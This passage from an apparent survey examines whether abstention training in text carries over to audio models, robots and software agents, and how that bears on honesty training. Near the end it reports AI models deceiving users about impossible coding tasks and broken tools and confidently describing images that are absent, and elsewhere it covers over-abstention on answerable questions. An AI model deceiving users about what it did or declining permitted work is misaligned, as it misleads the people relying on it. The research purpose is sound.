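The researchers also trained a probe on Qwen2-Audio's activations from before it replied, to predict which unanswerable questions the model would answer anyway. The probe achieved an AUROC of 77.3 percent. Disagreement among ten sampled replies predicted this no better than chance, because the model either answered every time or abstained every time on 92 percent of these questions. The probe result is only limited evidence that models recognise when an answer is missing, because the probe was given only unanswerable questions and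 could not learn to tell them from answerable ones. The AUROC is also imprecise, because the model tended to abstain on only 25 of the 235 questions.

### Questions about the sound itself

Apart from CLUE's inconclusive result for sound, most evidence comes from models that nobody had specially trained to abstain. Kuan and Lee (2026), in *AQUA-Bench*, turned answerable multiple-choice questions about recordings into three kinds of unanswerable one:

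- The correct option is missing, as when the recording is of a dog and the choices are a cat, a bird, a lion and a frog.
- The options don't fit the question, as when it asks for an instrument and the choices are moods.
- The recording can't settle the question, as when it contains a bark and the question asks what colour the dog is.

In each case the model should choose an added option such as "None of the above". The table shows results for animal sounds, in percent. The last three columns count only recordings that the model identified correctly in the original question, so misidentified sounds explain few of the failures.

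| Model | Original question | Correct option missing | Options don't fit | Recording can't settle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 96.4 | 20.5 | 83.6 | 86.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, reasoning first | 96.4 | 59.1 | 91.6 | 89.6 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 77.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| BALSa-MA | 96.4 | 74.9 | 90.2 | 79.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8 | 55.3 | 82.0 | 64.6 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 86.1 | 51.0 | 86.1 | 80.0 |

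Most of these models did worst when the correct option was missing, as LLaVA did with pictures. This is the only one of the three cases that requires listening, because the model has to compare the options with the sound to notice that "dog" is missing. In the other two cases, a model can tell from the words alone that moods aren't instruments or that a bark has no colour, so abstention learned in text could produce good scores.

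Kuan and Lee attribute the failures to a bias towards picking one of the listed answers. When they told models to choose "None of the above" if no answer was right, or "Unanswerable" if the recording lacked the details, every model improved. They conclude that the models have the ability but often don't use it. Reasoning before answering also helped Qwen2.5-Omni, whereas training on reasoning reduced abstention on AbstentionBench's text questions. But Kuan and Lee don't report how often models abstained on answerable questions, so the models may just have become more likely to choose the extra option, whether or not it was right.

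Audio Flamingo 3's scores near zero may simply reflect the position of the abstention option. Grace and Wang (2026), in *Broadening Uncertainty Estimation for Audio Question Answering Across Methods, Formats, and Inputs*, point out that the benchmark always puts abstention last, as option E. When they moved the correct answer through all five positions, the model was right 19.7 percent of the time with it at E and 54.5 percent with it elsewhere. When they removed the options, the average accuracy of four models rose from 49.9 to 59.4 percent on AQUA-Bench but fell sharply on three other benchmarks. They suggest that models abstain more easily in their own words. However, the two AQUA-Bench averages cover different questions, because the version without options had to leave out the items with a missing option, which are the hardest.

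*HalluAudio* (2026) reports that, when replying freely, many models write a fluent transcript of a clip that contains no intelligible speech. *MISHAP-Bench* (2026), another test of hallucination in audio models, found that most models abstain least on music, where every model also accepts false premises most often. Qwen2.5-Omni had low hallucination rates on sound and speech, but it abstained on about three quarters of the knowledge questions there.

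Ma, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Large Audio Language Model*, argue that one skill nevertheless covers sound, music and speech. They adapted R-Tuning to Qwen2-Audio by asking each question about a recording five times and replacing the answer with "I don't know" unless all five replies were right. They call the result a "meta ability" that transfers between types of audio. Their test of transfer is whether

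$$\log\frac{\Delta_{\text{Hum}}}{\Delta_{\text{Con}}} > 0$$

where $\Delta_{\text{Hum}}$ is the share of previously wrong answers that are no longer wrong, and $\Delta_{\text{Con}}$ is the share of previously right answers that are no longer right. That is a low bar, since a model that lost 49 percent of its right answers and half of its wrong ones would pass. Training cut wrong answers from 44.4 to 31.9 percent of all questions and right answers from 55.6 to 53.7 percent. A prompt inviting "I don't know" did nearly as well without any training, with 32.9 percent wrong and 52.1 percent right. All the training examples included recordings, so the study can support transfer between types of audio but not transfer from text.

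### Uncertainty scores for audio

A model that rarely abstains may still be less confident when it is wrong. *Walking Through Uncertainty* (2026) made a first systematic comparison of ways to measure uncertainty in audio models, testing three models on benchmarks that included AQUA-Bench. Grace and Wang extended the comparison to more measures and to questions without answer options. Both studies measure uncertainty, not abstention.

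On multiple-choice questions, the simplest score, the probability of the model's first token, worked best. It separated right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 74.0 percent, compared with 70.8 percent for disagreement among ten sampled answers. Across the four models, its AUROC ranged from 51.0 to 73.0 percent on AQUA-Bench and from 78.8 to 86.0 percent on MMAU, a general audio benchmark.

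Asking models whether the recording supported their answer gave more extreme results on AQUA-Bench. The AUROC was 91.0 percent for Qwen2.5-Omni, which resembles He and Chen's finding that VLMs are better at judging whether a question is answerable than at acting on that judgment. But it was only 57.5 percent for Qwen2-Audio, and Phi-4-multimodal did much worse than guessing, at 27.0 percent. The low scores may arise because a model can answer "no" when asked whether a recording "supports" the answer "None of the above", even when that answer is correct.

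Grace and Wang then removed either the recording or the question but kept the answer options. Without the recording, accuracy fell by 17.8 points and the AUROC of the main scores by about 10. Without the question, accuracy fell by only 3.5 points and AUROC by 1, probably because the options often reveal what the question was. The models became somewhat more uncertain without the recording, as they should, but their uncertainty also became a poorer guide to which answers were wrong. A fixed threshold for abstaining would therefore work less well when the recording is missing.

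### Blanked video and removed sound

Omni-modal models can also answer a question about one input by using another. In *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others*, Chen, Chakka and colleagues (2025) asked models what short clips showed and what they sounded like. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the sound in 60 percent of the clips with the sound on and in 96 percent with it off. The source of each sound was visible, so the model could infer the sound from the picture.

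To correct this, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on clips in which picture and sound either matched or conflicted, such as a church bell with the sound of a barking dog. Each question asked about either the picture or the sound, and the model had to answer from that input. Every clip had both picture and sound, and no question offered abstention as an option. The training therefore taught the model which input to use, and any abstention it learned was a side effect.

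Chen and colleagues then removed one input, asked the model about it and added "None of the above" to the options. With the video blanked, the model correctly chose that option 90.27 percent of the time, up from 10.94 percent before training. With the sound removed, the rate fell from 9.86 percent to 0. They don't report how often the trained model chose "None of the above" for intact clips, but the zero for sound shows that it didn't choose that option for every question.

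They suspect that the picture still dominates, so that the model reports a bark when the picture shows a dog. But when the sound was missing and the options didn't include "None of the above", the trained model named the sound that matched the picture only 16 percent of the time, down from 54 percent before training. This fits their explanation poorly, because the model had largely stopped relying on the picture, yet it picked some other sound instead of abstaining. It may treat silence as a faint sound but a black screen as no picture at all, though the experiment doesn't test this. Whatever the cause, the same training of the same backbone led to abstention when the picture was missing but not when the sound was. Successful transfer from text to pictures would therefore not show that abstention also transfers to sound.

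### When the inputs disagree

*Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez, 2026) tests what happens when all the inputs are present but conflict. Each item in the benchmark, OMD-Bench, starts with a video, a recording and a written description of the same thing, such as someone playing a guitar. Answering the question requires recognizing what is shown and recalling a fact about it, such as how many strings a guitar has. The researchers then replaced one, two or all three inputs with material about other things. The table shows the percentage of questions on which people and models abstained, using generated videos and sounds and no step-by-step reasoning prompt.

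| | None replaced | One | Two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 97.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 7.5 | 18.2 | 43.8 | 81.4 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 3.9 | 10.5 | 28.5 | 63.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 1.2 | 5.5 | 20.0 | 59.6 |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 14.9 |

The models abstained more often as the conflict between inputs grew, but not often enough when no input was left to support an answer. They also abstained more often than the annotators when two inputs had been replaced. This is arguably not a fault, since a cautious person could reasonably decline to answer if the video, sound and text all showed different things. The annotators probably answered because only one of the three matched any of the answer options.

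Some models' confidence barely fell in response to the conflict. Gemini 2.5's average confidence was 99.7 percent on the intact items and 96.9 percent on those with every input replaced. Asking for step-by-step reasoning brought most models closer to the human abstention rates overall, but it lowered Gemini 2.0's abstention rate on the fully replaced items from 81.4 to 50.8 percent.

The models also relied most on text and least on sound. On average, they responded correctly 79.6 percent of the time when only the text was intact, 68.7 percent when only the video was, and 36.4 percent when only the sound was. Human annotators recognized the subject almost equally well from each input alone, although the written descriptions may still have given the models richer clues. A model that relies this heavily on text might abstain correctly when a written description lacks the answer, but answer from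 a misleading description when the only good evidence is in the sound.

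## Whether abstention reaches robots and software agents

A robot that lacks the knowledge or evidence to carry out an instruction can ask a question, report that it can't do the task, or stop moving. The best response depends on what is missing. If someone asks for their favourite drink and there are several drinks on the table, the robot should ask which one. If someone tells it to put a keyboard inside a cup, it should report that the keyboard won't fit. Stopping suits doubts that arise mid-movement, but it can be dangerous, for example when the robot is holding a pan of hot oil.

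How far abstention training in text carries over probably depends on how closely the output resembles text. A model in a robot may answer questions about a scene, write a plan in words for another system to carry out, or produce the movements itself. Answers are closest to what text training covers. A plan is also text, but the model writes it in a role meant to get things done. Movements are in a format that text training doesn't include. If abstention transfers at all, it should therefore transfer best to answers, then to plans, then to movements. Researchers have studied these outputs with different models and tasks, so their results can't confirm this order. The results fit the expected drop from plans to movements much better than the one from answers to plans.

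### Questions about a home

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, first checked how often people ask a robot something it can't answer. They showed 50 people videos of homes and collected 500 questions, 32.4 percent of which lacked the context needed for an answer. They then built AbstainEQA, a benchmark that pairs 1,636 unanswerable questions with 1,636 answerable ones from an older collection. In its main setting, the model receives images recorded on a tour of a home and answers in words. The table gives abstention recall in percent.

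| Why the model should abstain | Example | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information missing | Who put the vase there? | 99.1 | 86.3 | 51.9 | 83.4 |
| Needs physical action | What is in the closed box? | 98.7 | 60.9 | 25.1 | 20.3 |
| False premise | What is the (absent) teddy bear made of? | 94.2 | 39.7 | 13.2 | 10.0 |
| Matter of taste | Is the painting beautiful? | 75.2 | 15.1 | 13.4 | 14.8 |
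| Unclear referent | What is on the white cabinet? (There are several.) | 88.6 | 4.4 | 3.7 | 10.6 |
| All | | 91.2 | 42.8 | 22.2 | 28.6 |

Models did best when the images contained nothing to answer from and worst when they offered several possible answers. Madhusudhan and colleagues found much the same pattern in their tests with pictures and documents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained on only 1.0 percent of the unanswerable questions. The questions about taste are a doubtful test, because a model that offers an opinion on a painting hasn't obviously failed, and a quarter of the human answers also gave an opinion.

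Prompting raised recall but didn't make the models more selective. Because the benchmark has equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, the over-abstention rate $o$ follows from recall $r$ and precision $p$, the share of abstentions that were right:

$$o = \frac{r(1-p)}{p}$$

With an ordinary prompt, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had 28.6 percent recall and 76.9 percent precision, which implies an over-abstention rate of 8.6 percent. A short reminder that some questions require abstention raised recall to 75.9 percent and over-abstention to 57.6 percent. A detailed prompt that explained all five categories gave 61.9 percent recall and 41.2 percent over-abstention. Recall minus over-abstention was 20, 18 and 21 points for the three prompts, so the prompts only changed how readily the model declined. A system that first explores the home did even worse with the detailed prompt. Its recall reached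 99.5 percent, but by the same calculation it also declined almost every answerable question.

Fine-tuning seems to work far better, until one removes the pictures.

| System | Recall | Over-abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untuned | 26.9 | 7.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 83.3 | 10.2 |
| Fine-tuned, random pictures | 83.3 | 11.4 |
| Fine-tuned, no pictures | 86.1 | 13.1 |
| Simple classifier that counts words | 85.1 | 13.3 |

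The over-abstention rates again come from recall and precision. A classifier that only counts the words in the question does about as well as a 7-billion-parameter VLM given the right pictures, because certain words, such as "who" and "design", tend to mark unanswerable questions. He and Chen found similar cues in other benchmarks, but here a trained VLM evidently relied on them. Wu and colleagues also show that the VLM gave the same reply to one question in different homes, although the question was answerable in only some of them.

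Researchers could ask the same question about two homes, one that contains the answer and one that doesn't, so that a model can't score well from the wording alone.

When a robot has to look for the answer, failing to abstain also makes its search worse. Annotators wrote unanswerable versions of 184 questions, keeping the original target object, and a robot searched a simulated home for the evidence. It reached a suitable viewpoint in 61.4 percent of cases, down from 77.2 percent with the answerable versions, and processed 51 images per question instead of 36. Some searches became longer and others ended too soon. More abstention wouldn't always help, since a robot may have to search the whole kitchen before it can tell that a cup is missing. *VLN-NF* tests this situation with targets that a robot can only confirm are missing by exploring.

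### Plans in words

Yeke and colleagues tested abstention in models that plan a robot's actions, using 6,069 instructions that no robot should carry out as given. They took 1,250 images from five robotics datasets and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 list the objects in each, along with plausible objects that were absent. They then used fixed rules to find reasons to abstain, such as two bowls of the same colour, and templates to turn these into instructions. A mistake in the list of objects can therefore produce a wrong label. The table gives the percentage of instructions on which each model abstained.

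| Gap (number of instructions) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | GPT-5.4 | Qwen 3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object absent (1,250) | 75.2 | 59.4 | 31.7 | 10.4 | 23.2 |
| Instruction too vague (1,246) | 20.5 | 23.7 | 2.6 | 19.3 | 1.8 |
| Needs another sense or ability (1,067) | 44.8 | 17.9 | 19.6 | 8.5 | 9.5 |
| Already done (957) | 28.5 | 7.2 | 7.0 | 3.6 | 7.6 |
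| Contradictory (837) | 36.3 | 26.5 | 16.6 | 29.0 | 5.4 |
| Several matching objects (420) | 6.0 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Depends on the user's taste (242) | 31.8 | 30.6 | 60.3 | 16.9 | 5.4 |
| Physically impossible (50) | 26.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 |
| All | 39.0 | 26.4 | 16.5 | 12.9 | 9.2 |

Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview, Google's specialized robot planner, abstained less than half as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model. The table gives little evidence that robot training weakened an ability the general model had. GPT-5.4 and Qwen 3.5 27B are also general-purpose models, and they abstained less often than the planner. The planner also did almost twice as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash when the instruction depended on the user's taste, which a general loss of ability wouldn't explain. The two Google models may differ in age, size and training data, and any of these could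 matter more than robot training. Measuring a loss would require testing the planner's starting model before and after robot training.

The planner still seems able to decline when prompted differently. On a sample of 1,000 instructions, it abstained on 18.2 percent with the standard prompt and on 90.8 percent when the prompt listed the situations that call for abstention. GPT-5.4 Mini's rate rose from 15.4 to 88.3 percent. The standard prompt asked for "what you would do to complete the task" and didn't mention declining, so the low rates partly reflect the role it gave the models. However, a similar list of reasons led one system to decline nearly everything on AbstainEQA, and the robot benchmark can't show whether the prompted planner would still carry out feasible instructions, such as fetching a cup that is there.

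Some of the failures are also debatable. The models almost never abstained when several objects matched the description, but if a person asks for "the red bowl" and there are two identical ones, bringing either may be more helpful than asking. Yeke and colleagues sorted GPT-5.4's failures by type. In the largest group (964 cases), the model picked one plausible target without asking. In another 287, it planned to search for the object first, which is sensible for a robot with a single camera view, provided it reports back if the search fails. The 430 plans that involved an invented object are harder to excuse.

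GPT-5.4 Mini got worse at abstaining when it reasoned more, abstaining on 14.8 percent of the instructions at the low reasoning setting and 9.8 percent at the high one. Reasoning also tended to lower recall on AbstainEQA and on the text questions in AbstentionBench. The robot benchmark dates from May 2026, so it doesn't cover models released since then.

### Asking for help when several plans remain

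A planner can also abstain without abstention training if another program reads its probabilities. Ren, Dixit and colleagues introduced an early method of this kind, KnowNo, in *Robots That Ask for Help* (2023). KnowNo uses a language model to assign probabilities to several candidate plans, then uses a statistical technique called conformal prediction to select which to keep. If more than one plan remains, the robot asks a person to choose.

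The threshold comes from examples. Researchers collect $n$ instructions for which they know the right plan and compute a score for each, $s_i = 1 - p(y_i)$, where $p(y_i)$ is the probability that the model gave to the right plan. A high score means that the model thought the right plan unlikely. They also choose an acceptable error rate $\varepsilon$. With $\hat q$ as the score in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil$, counting from the smallest, the robot keeps the set

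$$C = \{\, y : p(y) \ge 1 - \hat q \,\}$$

If new instructions come from the same distribution as the examples, $C$ contains the right plan with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$.

Suppose there are 99 examples and an acceptable error rate of 10 percent. The relevant score is then the 90th smallest. If it is 0.80, the robot keeps every plan with a probability of at least 0.20. A blue mug, a white mug and a glass stand on the table, and the model gives these invented probabilities:

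| Plan | "Bring me the mug" | "Bring me the blue mug" |
|---|---|---|
| Bring the blue mug | 0.48 | 0.91 |
| Bring the white mug | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| Bring the glass | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Report that it can't be done | 0.05 | 0.02 |

For the first instruction, two plans pass the threshold, so the robot asks which mug the person wants. For the second, only one passes, so the robot fetches the blue mug. If the researchers allow only 5 percent errors, they use the 95th smallest score instead. If that score is 0.92, the threshold drops to 0.08, and the glass also stays on the list for the first instruction. A stricter error rate therefore makes the robot ask more often, or list more options when it asks.

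KnowNo handles ambiguity well, but it can't correct a confident mistake. Suppose someone has taken the blue mug away and the model still gives fetching it a score of 0.91. Only that plan passes the threshold, so the robot goes to fetch the mug. The guarantee still holds, because it covers the average over all instructions. A robot with a 10 percent error rate could make all its errors on instructions about absent objects.

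The uncertainty in KnowNo comes from the language model, and the examples only set the threshold, so KnowNo is one of the more plausible routes for transfer from text. If text training taught a model to spread its probability over several plans when the instruction is unclear, KnowNo would make the robot ask a question. Better calibration in text could therefore help a robot planner even if the planner never learned to write "I don't know".

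### Movements

Once a model produces movements directly, words have much less influence on whether it acts. In *ConflictVLA-Bench*, Hou, Wu and Chang (2026) tested eight VLAs in a simulator with instructions that contradict themselves, name absent objects, misdescribe where things are or require something physically impossible. They derived all 1,413 conflicts from tasks the robots could usually complete, and compared each attempt with the same model's attempt at the valid instruction from the same starting position.

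A robot that doesn't complete an impossible task may have declined, or it may have tried and failed. To distinguish the two, Hou and colleagues examined the arm's movements in cases where the model completed the valid instruction but not the conflicting one. They measured how far the arm approached the original object, as a percentage of its approach in the valid run, and how much smaller its motions were than in that run. An arm that abstained by holding still would score near 0 percent on approach and near 100 percent on motion reduction. The table gives both percentages for four of the models.

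| Model | Task completed, valid instruction | Original task completed, conflicting instruction | Approach in failed cases | Reduction in motion in failed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 78.7 | 22.5 | 68.7 | 37.0 |
| π0 | 93.1 | 57.6 | 68.8 | 13.3 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 92.1 | 63.2 | 67.7 | 19.9 |
| π0.5 | 94.5 | 77.2 | 58.6 | 19.2 |

OpenVLA's arm typically still went most of the way to the object, so its low completion rate doesn't establish that it abstained. The averages hide wide variation, though, and the arm may have held back in some of the failed cases. Its first 20 actions also closely followed the valid run, but this is weaker evidence against abstention, because both runs start from the same place and even a motionless arm would still be close to the other's path that early.

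Not every completed task is a clear failure either. If someone asks for the bowl to the left of the plate and the only bowl is on the right, picking it up may be what they wanted. Contradictory instructions are a better test of transfer from text, because the conflict is entirely in the words and can be detected without a camera. Given such instructions, π0.5 completed the original task 93.8 percent of the time, compared with 95.0 percent for the valid versions. Any ability to detect the contradictions therefore had little or no effect on the robot's actions. The result doesn't prove that an existing ability failed to transfer, because it is unknown whether π0.5's backbone would have rejected the same instructions in writing.

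One likely reason is that many VLAs hardly use the instruction. *LangForce* (2026) describes a VLA built on Qwen3-VL that had a 44.6 percent success rate on 24 simulated tasks after training without instructions, compared with 47.8 percent when trained with them. The test scenes closely resembled the training scenes, so the picture alone usually revealed the task. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) reports a model that put salad dressing in a basket when the instruction was a string of random letters. When the researchers removed the bottle, the arm still reached for its usual spot and grasped the air. If instructions have so little effect on what the arm does, text training that changes how the backbone reads them can't have much effect either. Training on scenes that allow several different tasks might make the instruction matter more.

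Prompts show the same contrast between plans and movements. Hou and colleagues added a request to the prompt to check the instruction and hold back if it contained a conflict. For π0-FAST, another of the eight models, completion of the original task under conflicting instructions fell by 20.8 points, but completion of valid tasks fell by 38.8. For OpenVLA, the drops were 5.4 and 20.2 points. The request apparently disrupted these two models without making them selective. None of the eight changed in the intended direction on all four measures of movement. By contrast, a similar request had raised the robot planner's abstention rate to over 90 percent.

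### Teaching robots to reject instructions

Researchers have had more success when they train rejection directly, usually by letting the model decline in words or with a special token before the arm moves. *RationalVLA* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025) joins a VLM to a separate movement policy and gives the VLM two new tokens, one for acting and one for rejecting. The rejection token sends the policy a vector of zeros, which stops it. The team trained the system on ordinary tasks and on 14,253 faulty instructions, such as a version of "push the blue block" that instead names an orange block that isn't there.

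In the test, the robot received one faulty instruction and then five ordinary tasks in unusual wording. The score was the average number of tasks it completed in a row. Rejecting the faulty instruction did not add to the score, but a robot that obeyed it might have moved something it needed later.

| System | How it rejects | Without a faulty instruction | With one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement policy alone | Trained to hold still | 1.42 | 0.88 |
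| GPT-4o in front of the same policy | Prompt only, no training | 1.42 | 1.30 |
| RationalVLA | Trained token | 2.48 | 2.26 |

RationalVLA has by far the highest score, but mostly because it understands unusual wording better. The faulty instruction lowered its score by 9 percent and that of the system with GPT-4o by 8 percent. Prompting GPT-4o to use an ability it already had thus limited the loss about as well as training one from scratch. The comparison is rough, since the 1.42 for GPT-4o is the policy's own score and doesn't account for any valid instructions that GPT-4o might have blocked. It still suggests that the easiest way to bring text abstention to a robot is to let a language model veto instructions before they reach the movement policy.

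In *Do What?*, Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) put both abilities in a single VLA, called IVA, which they trained to name the problem with an instruction and suggest an alternative. Asked to open a bottle that isn't there, IVA might reply that there is no bottle and ask whether the user means the drawer. Training left the vision and language encoders frozen and changed only adapters in the decoder. On nine simulated tasks, IVA detected all the plausible but false instructions and 95.6 percent of the absurd ones, such as opening an elephant. The model it was built on, trained only on valid instructions, detected none. IVA also completed 42.7 percent of the valid tasks, compared with the original's 38.7 percent, which suggests that it didn't often reject valid instructions.

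These detection rates come from the results table in Hsieh and colleagues' paper, but the abstract in the proceedings' online record gives a much smaller improvement. The test was fairly easy because it used the same nine tasks and the same kinds of false instruction as the training. With so few tasks, IVA could have learned which nouns belong to each scene without checking whether the named object was there. A better test would remove a familiar object from the scene.

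RationalVLA's token and IVA's replies both come from new training on robot scenes. The baseline's score of zero in the IVA study is only weak evidence that abstention can't survive the conversion of a language model into a VLA, because Hsieh and colleagues didn't test whether the baseline's backbone would have spotted the false instructions before the conversion. Even new training may teach abstention only for the cases it contains. Jang and colleagues' policies learned to hold still for empty instructions but not for impossible ones.

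### Confidence and failure detection

Some researchers estimate whether a robot will succeed so that a person or another program can step in, but they don't change how the robot behaves. Their work measures calibration or failure detection, not abstention.

Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, studied VLAs that produce movements as tokens. These models assign a probability to each possible value of each part of a movement, such as wrist rotation or gripper opening. Zollo and Zemel averaged the probabilities of the chosen values and used the result as the robot's confidence that it would complete the task. This estimate improved when they averaged it over several wordings of the same instruction. The model was systematically overconfident about some parts of the movement and underconfident about others. A small correction for each part, fitted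 to known successes and failures, addresses this.

Newer VLAs that generate continuous motion don't provide such probabilities. For these, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *VLAConf*, trained a small network to measure how familiar the robot's situation is. It reads the VLA's internal features, which stay fixed. Each moment in a set of successful demonstrations receives a random list of $+1$s and $-1$s, and the network learns to predict these lists. If a situation occurs only once, the network can memorize its list. If it occurs $n$ times with different lists, the best prediction is their average, in which the random signs largely cancel out. The expected mean square of that average is

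$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{d}\,\lVert \bar c \rVert^2\right] = \frac{1}{n}$$

where $\bar c$ is the average list and $d$ is its length. The value is 1 for a situation that occurred once and 0.01 for one that occurred 100 times, so a large output means that the situation is unfamiliar. The network also takes into account how far the task has progressed, because an open gripper is normal before a grasp but a bad sign after a lift. A second, simpler step converts the result into a probability of success. When the robot handed over to an expert at low confidence, it completed more tasks than without help.

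Familiarity may be a poor way to detect impossible instructions. If someone asks a robot for a cup that isn't in the kitchen, and the robot has seen that kitchen many times, almost everything about the situation is familiar. The network also receives a summary of the instruction, which might reveal the mismatch, but it was trained only on successful demonstrations, so it had no examples of an instruction that doesn't fit the scene.

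*Pre-VLA* (2026) takes a more direct approach, using a separately trained filter to check short sequences of movements before the robot executes them. The filter caught 98 percent of the invalid sequences and rejected 4.9 percent of the valid ones. Because valid sequences were far more common, only 72 percent of those it rejected were invalid. Over a long task, these false alarms could interrupt a robot often.

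All three methods read or check a model that was not trained to abstain. The first uses the VLA's own probabilities, VLAConf adds a new detector that reads the VLA's features, and *Pre-VLA* adds a new filter. Better text abstention in the backbone would help the filter least, and it would help the other two methods only if it changed those probabilities or features.

### Software agents

A software agent carries out tasks on a computer by calling tools or operating the screen. Its actions are much closer to text than a robot's. A tool call is text that names a function and supplies its inputs, so an agent can abstain by writing a sentence instead of the call. Abstention learned in text should therefore transfer more easily to tool use than to robot movements, but this is an inference from the format, and the robot results can't confirm it.

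However, the format also creates pressure to guess. Suppose a user writes "Book me a table at the usual place", and the booking tool requires a restaurant, a date and a time. The agent may know none of these, but the call is invalid until every field is filled. A planner can fill such a gap by inventing something, as GPT-5.4 did when it made plans for objects that weren't in the picture. The agent should ask for the missing details. If the user wants a train ticket and the only tool books restaurants, the agent should report that it has no suitable tool.

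An agent that operates a screen has to interpret screenshots correctly, and may have to search several menus, before it can tell that a program lacks a feature. OSWorld, a 2024 benchmark of computer tasks, includes some infeasible tasks and gives the agent an explicit action for declaring failure. This makes abstention easy to express, but the agent still has to detect that the task is infeasible.

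Long tasks also require more reliable abstention than single questions. If an agent has a 5 percent chance of acting on an unsupported guess at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one such guess in 20 steps is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64 percent. Some of the resulting actions will be easy to undo, such as opening the wrong menu, but others will be hard to undo, such as sending an email or deleting a file. An agent may also be halfway through a task before it discovers that it lacks information it needs. It then has to stop, leave things in a sensible state and tell the user what it has and hasn't done, which requires honest self-reports as well as abstention.

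## What failed transfer would imply for honesty training

Honesty training is any training that aims to make a model's statements match what it knows and believes. Abstention training is one kind. If a model learned from text to admit ignorance but still bluffed about photographs, a critic could argue that the training had never made it honest. The argument has three premises:

1. Developers intend honesty training to instil a disposition, meaning a standing tendency to report uncertainty instead of guessing.
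2. A model with that disposition shows it wherever it is uncertain, whether the question comes as text, a picture or a sound.
3. If a model abstains on text but not on pictures, the training only taught it to respond to cues in text.

The critic concludes that a good score on a text test is poor evidence of honesty in general. The argument is still hypothetical, because the closest existing experiment, CLUE, measured probabilities instead of abstention and was inconclusive.

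### A disposition or a set of habits

Developers and researchers usually describe the goal of honesty training without limiting it to any topic or kind of input. *Alignment for Honesty*, for example, argues that models should "proactively refuse to answer questions when they lack knowledge" without becoming too cautious.

The training is often more specific. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes how the company rewarded gpt-5-thinking, a reasoning model, for admitting that it couldn't complete a task. OpenAI built the tasks around situations in which earlier models had deceived users, such as coding jobs with an obstacle that nobody could remove, broken tools, and questions about an image that wasn't there. The table gives percentages for the model and its predecessor, o3.

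| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive replies, impossible coding tasks | 47 | 17 |
| Deceptive replies, broken browsing tools | 61 | 11 |
| Deceptive replies, chart questions without the chart | 87 | 9 |
| Abstention recall, AbstentionBench | 44 | 53 |

The model improved greatly on tests that resemble its training but only modestly on AbstentionBench's varied text questions. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of this training. Still, the pattern looks more like several learned habits than one disposition.

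The improvement on missing images may also be narrow. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from questions in 20 categories, including medicine and science. The leading models they tested, including GPT-5, confidently described the missing images more than 60 percent of the time on average. With extra instructions of the kind common in evaluations, most did so 90 to 100 percent of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's, because OpenAI's test used only charts and the two teams may have tested different versions of GPT-5. But a rate of 9 percent on missing charts doesn't establish a general disposition to abstain.

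So the critic is right about the goal, though a training method that produces only a few useful habits can still be worth using.

### Mistaken or dishonest

The main reply to the critic is that the word "uncertain" in the second premise doesn't describe a model that fails to notice a gap in a picture. Such a model answers wrongly because it has misread the picture, so it is mistaken but not dishonest.

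Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, make this distinction precise. An answer is truthful if it is true. It is honest if it is the answer that the agent itself considers most probable. For a question about a quantity $Y$, the answer $y$ is honest if

$$\Pr\nolimits_A(Y = y \mid o) \ge \Pr\nolimits_A(Y = \hat y \mid o) \quad \text{for every alternative } \hat y$$

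where $\Pr_A$ stands for the agent's own probabilities and $o$ for what it observes. Their example is a football referee who relies on linesmen. If a usually accurate linesman wrongly reports an offside and the referee repeats the call, the referee is honest but not truthful. A second referee wrongly believes that his linesmen have taken bribes, so he overrules a correct report. He is honest too. The first referee lacked the right information, and the second had it but misjudged it.

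A VLM can fail because its encoder loses a detail before the backbone receives it, or because the backbone receives the detail and misinterprets it. In both cases, the model needs better perception more than honesty training. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) applies the same distinction between ability and honesty to testing. It compares a model's statements with its beliefs, so a knowledgeable model doesn't score as honest merely for being right.

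The formal definition needs a change before it fits abstention, because it never requires "I don't know". If a model thinks one number plate is slightly more probable than any other, stating that plate counts as honest even if its probability is one in a million. Friedl and colleagues chose this best-guess reading deliberately, and note that other readings of a question would need other definitions. For abstention, one could require that a flat answer is honest only if

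$$\max_y \Pr\nolimits_A(Y = y \mid o) \ge t$$

for some threshold $t$. Below the threshold, the model should abstain or label its answer as a guess.

Suppose $t$ is 0.8 and someone shows a model a photograph of a bus timetable and asks when the last bus leaves. The last visible time is 23:10. The probabilities in the table are invented.

| Timetable | Model's probability for 23:10 | Reply | Assessment |
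|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker hides the last row | 0.95 | "23:10" | Honest mistake |
| Sticker hides the last row | 0.30 | "23:10" | Dishonest |
| Sticker hides the last row | 0.30 | "I don't know" | Honest abstention |
| Complete | 0.95 | "I don't know" | Dishonest over-abstention |

The cases in the first two rows look identical to a user and count equally against a model's abstention recall, but only the second is a failure of honesty.

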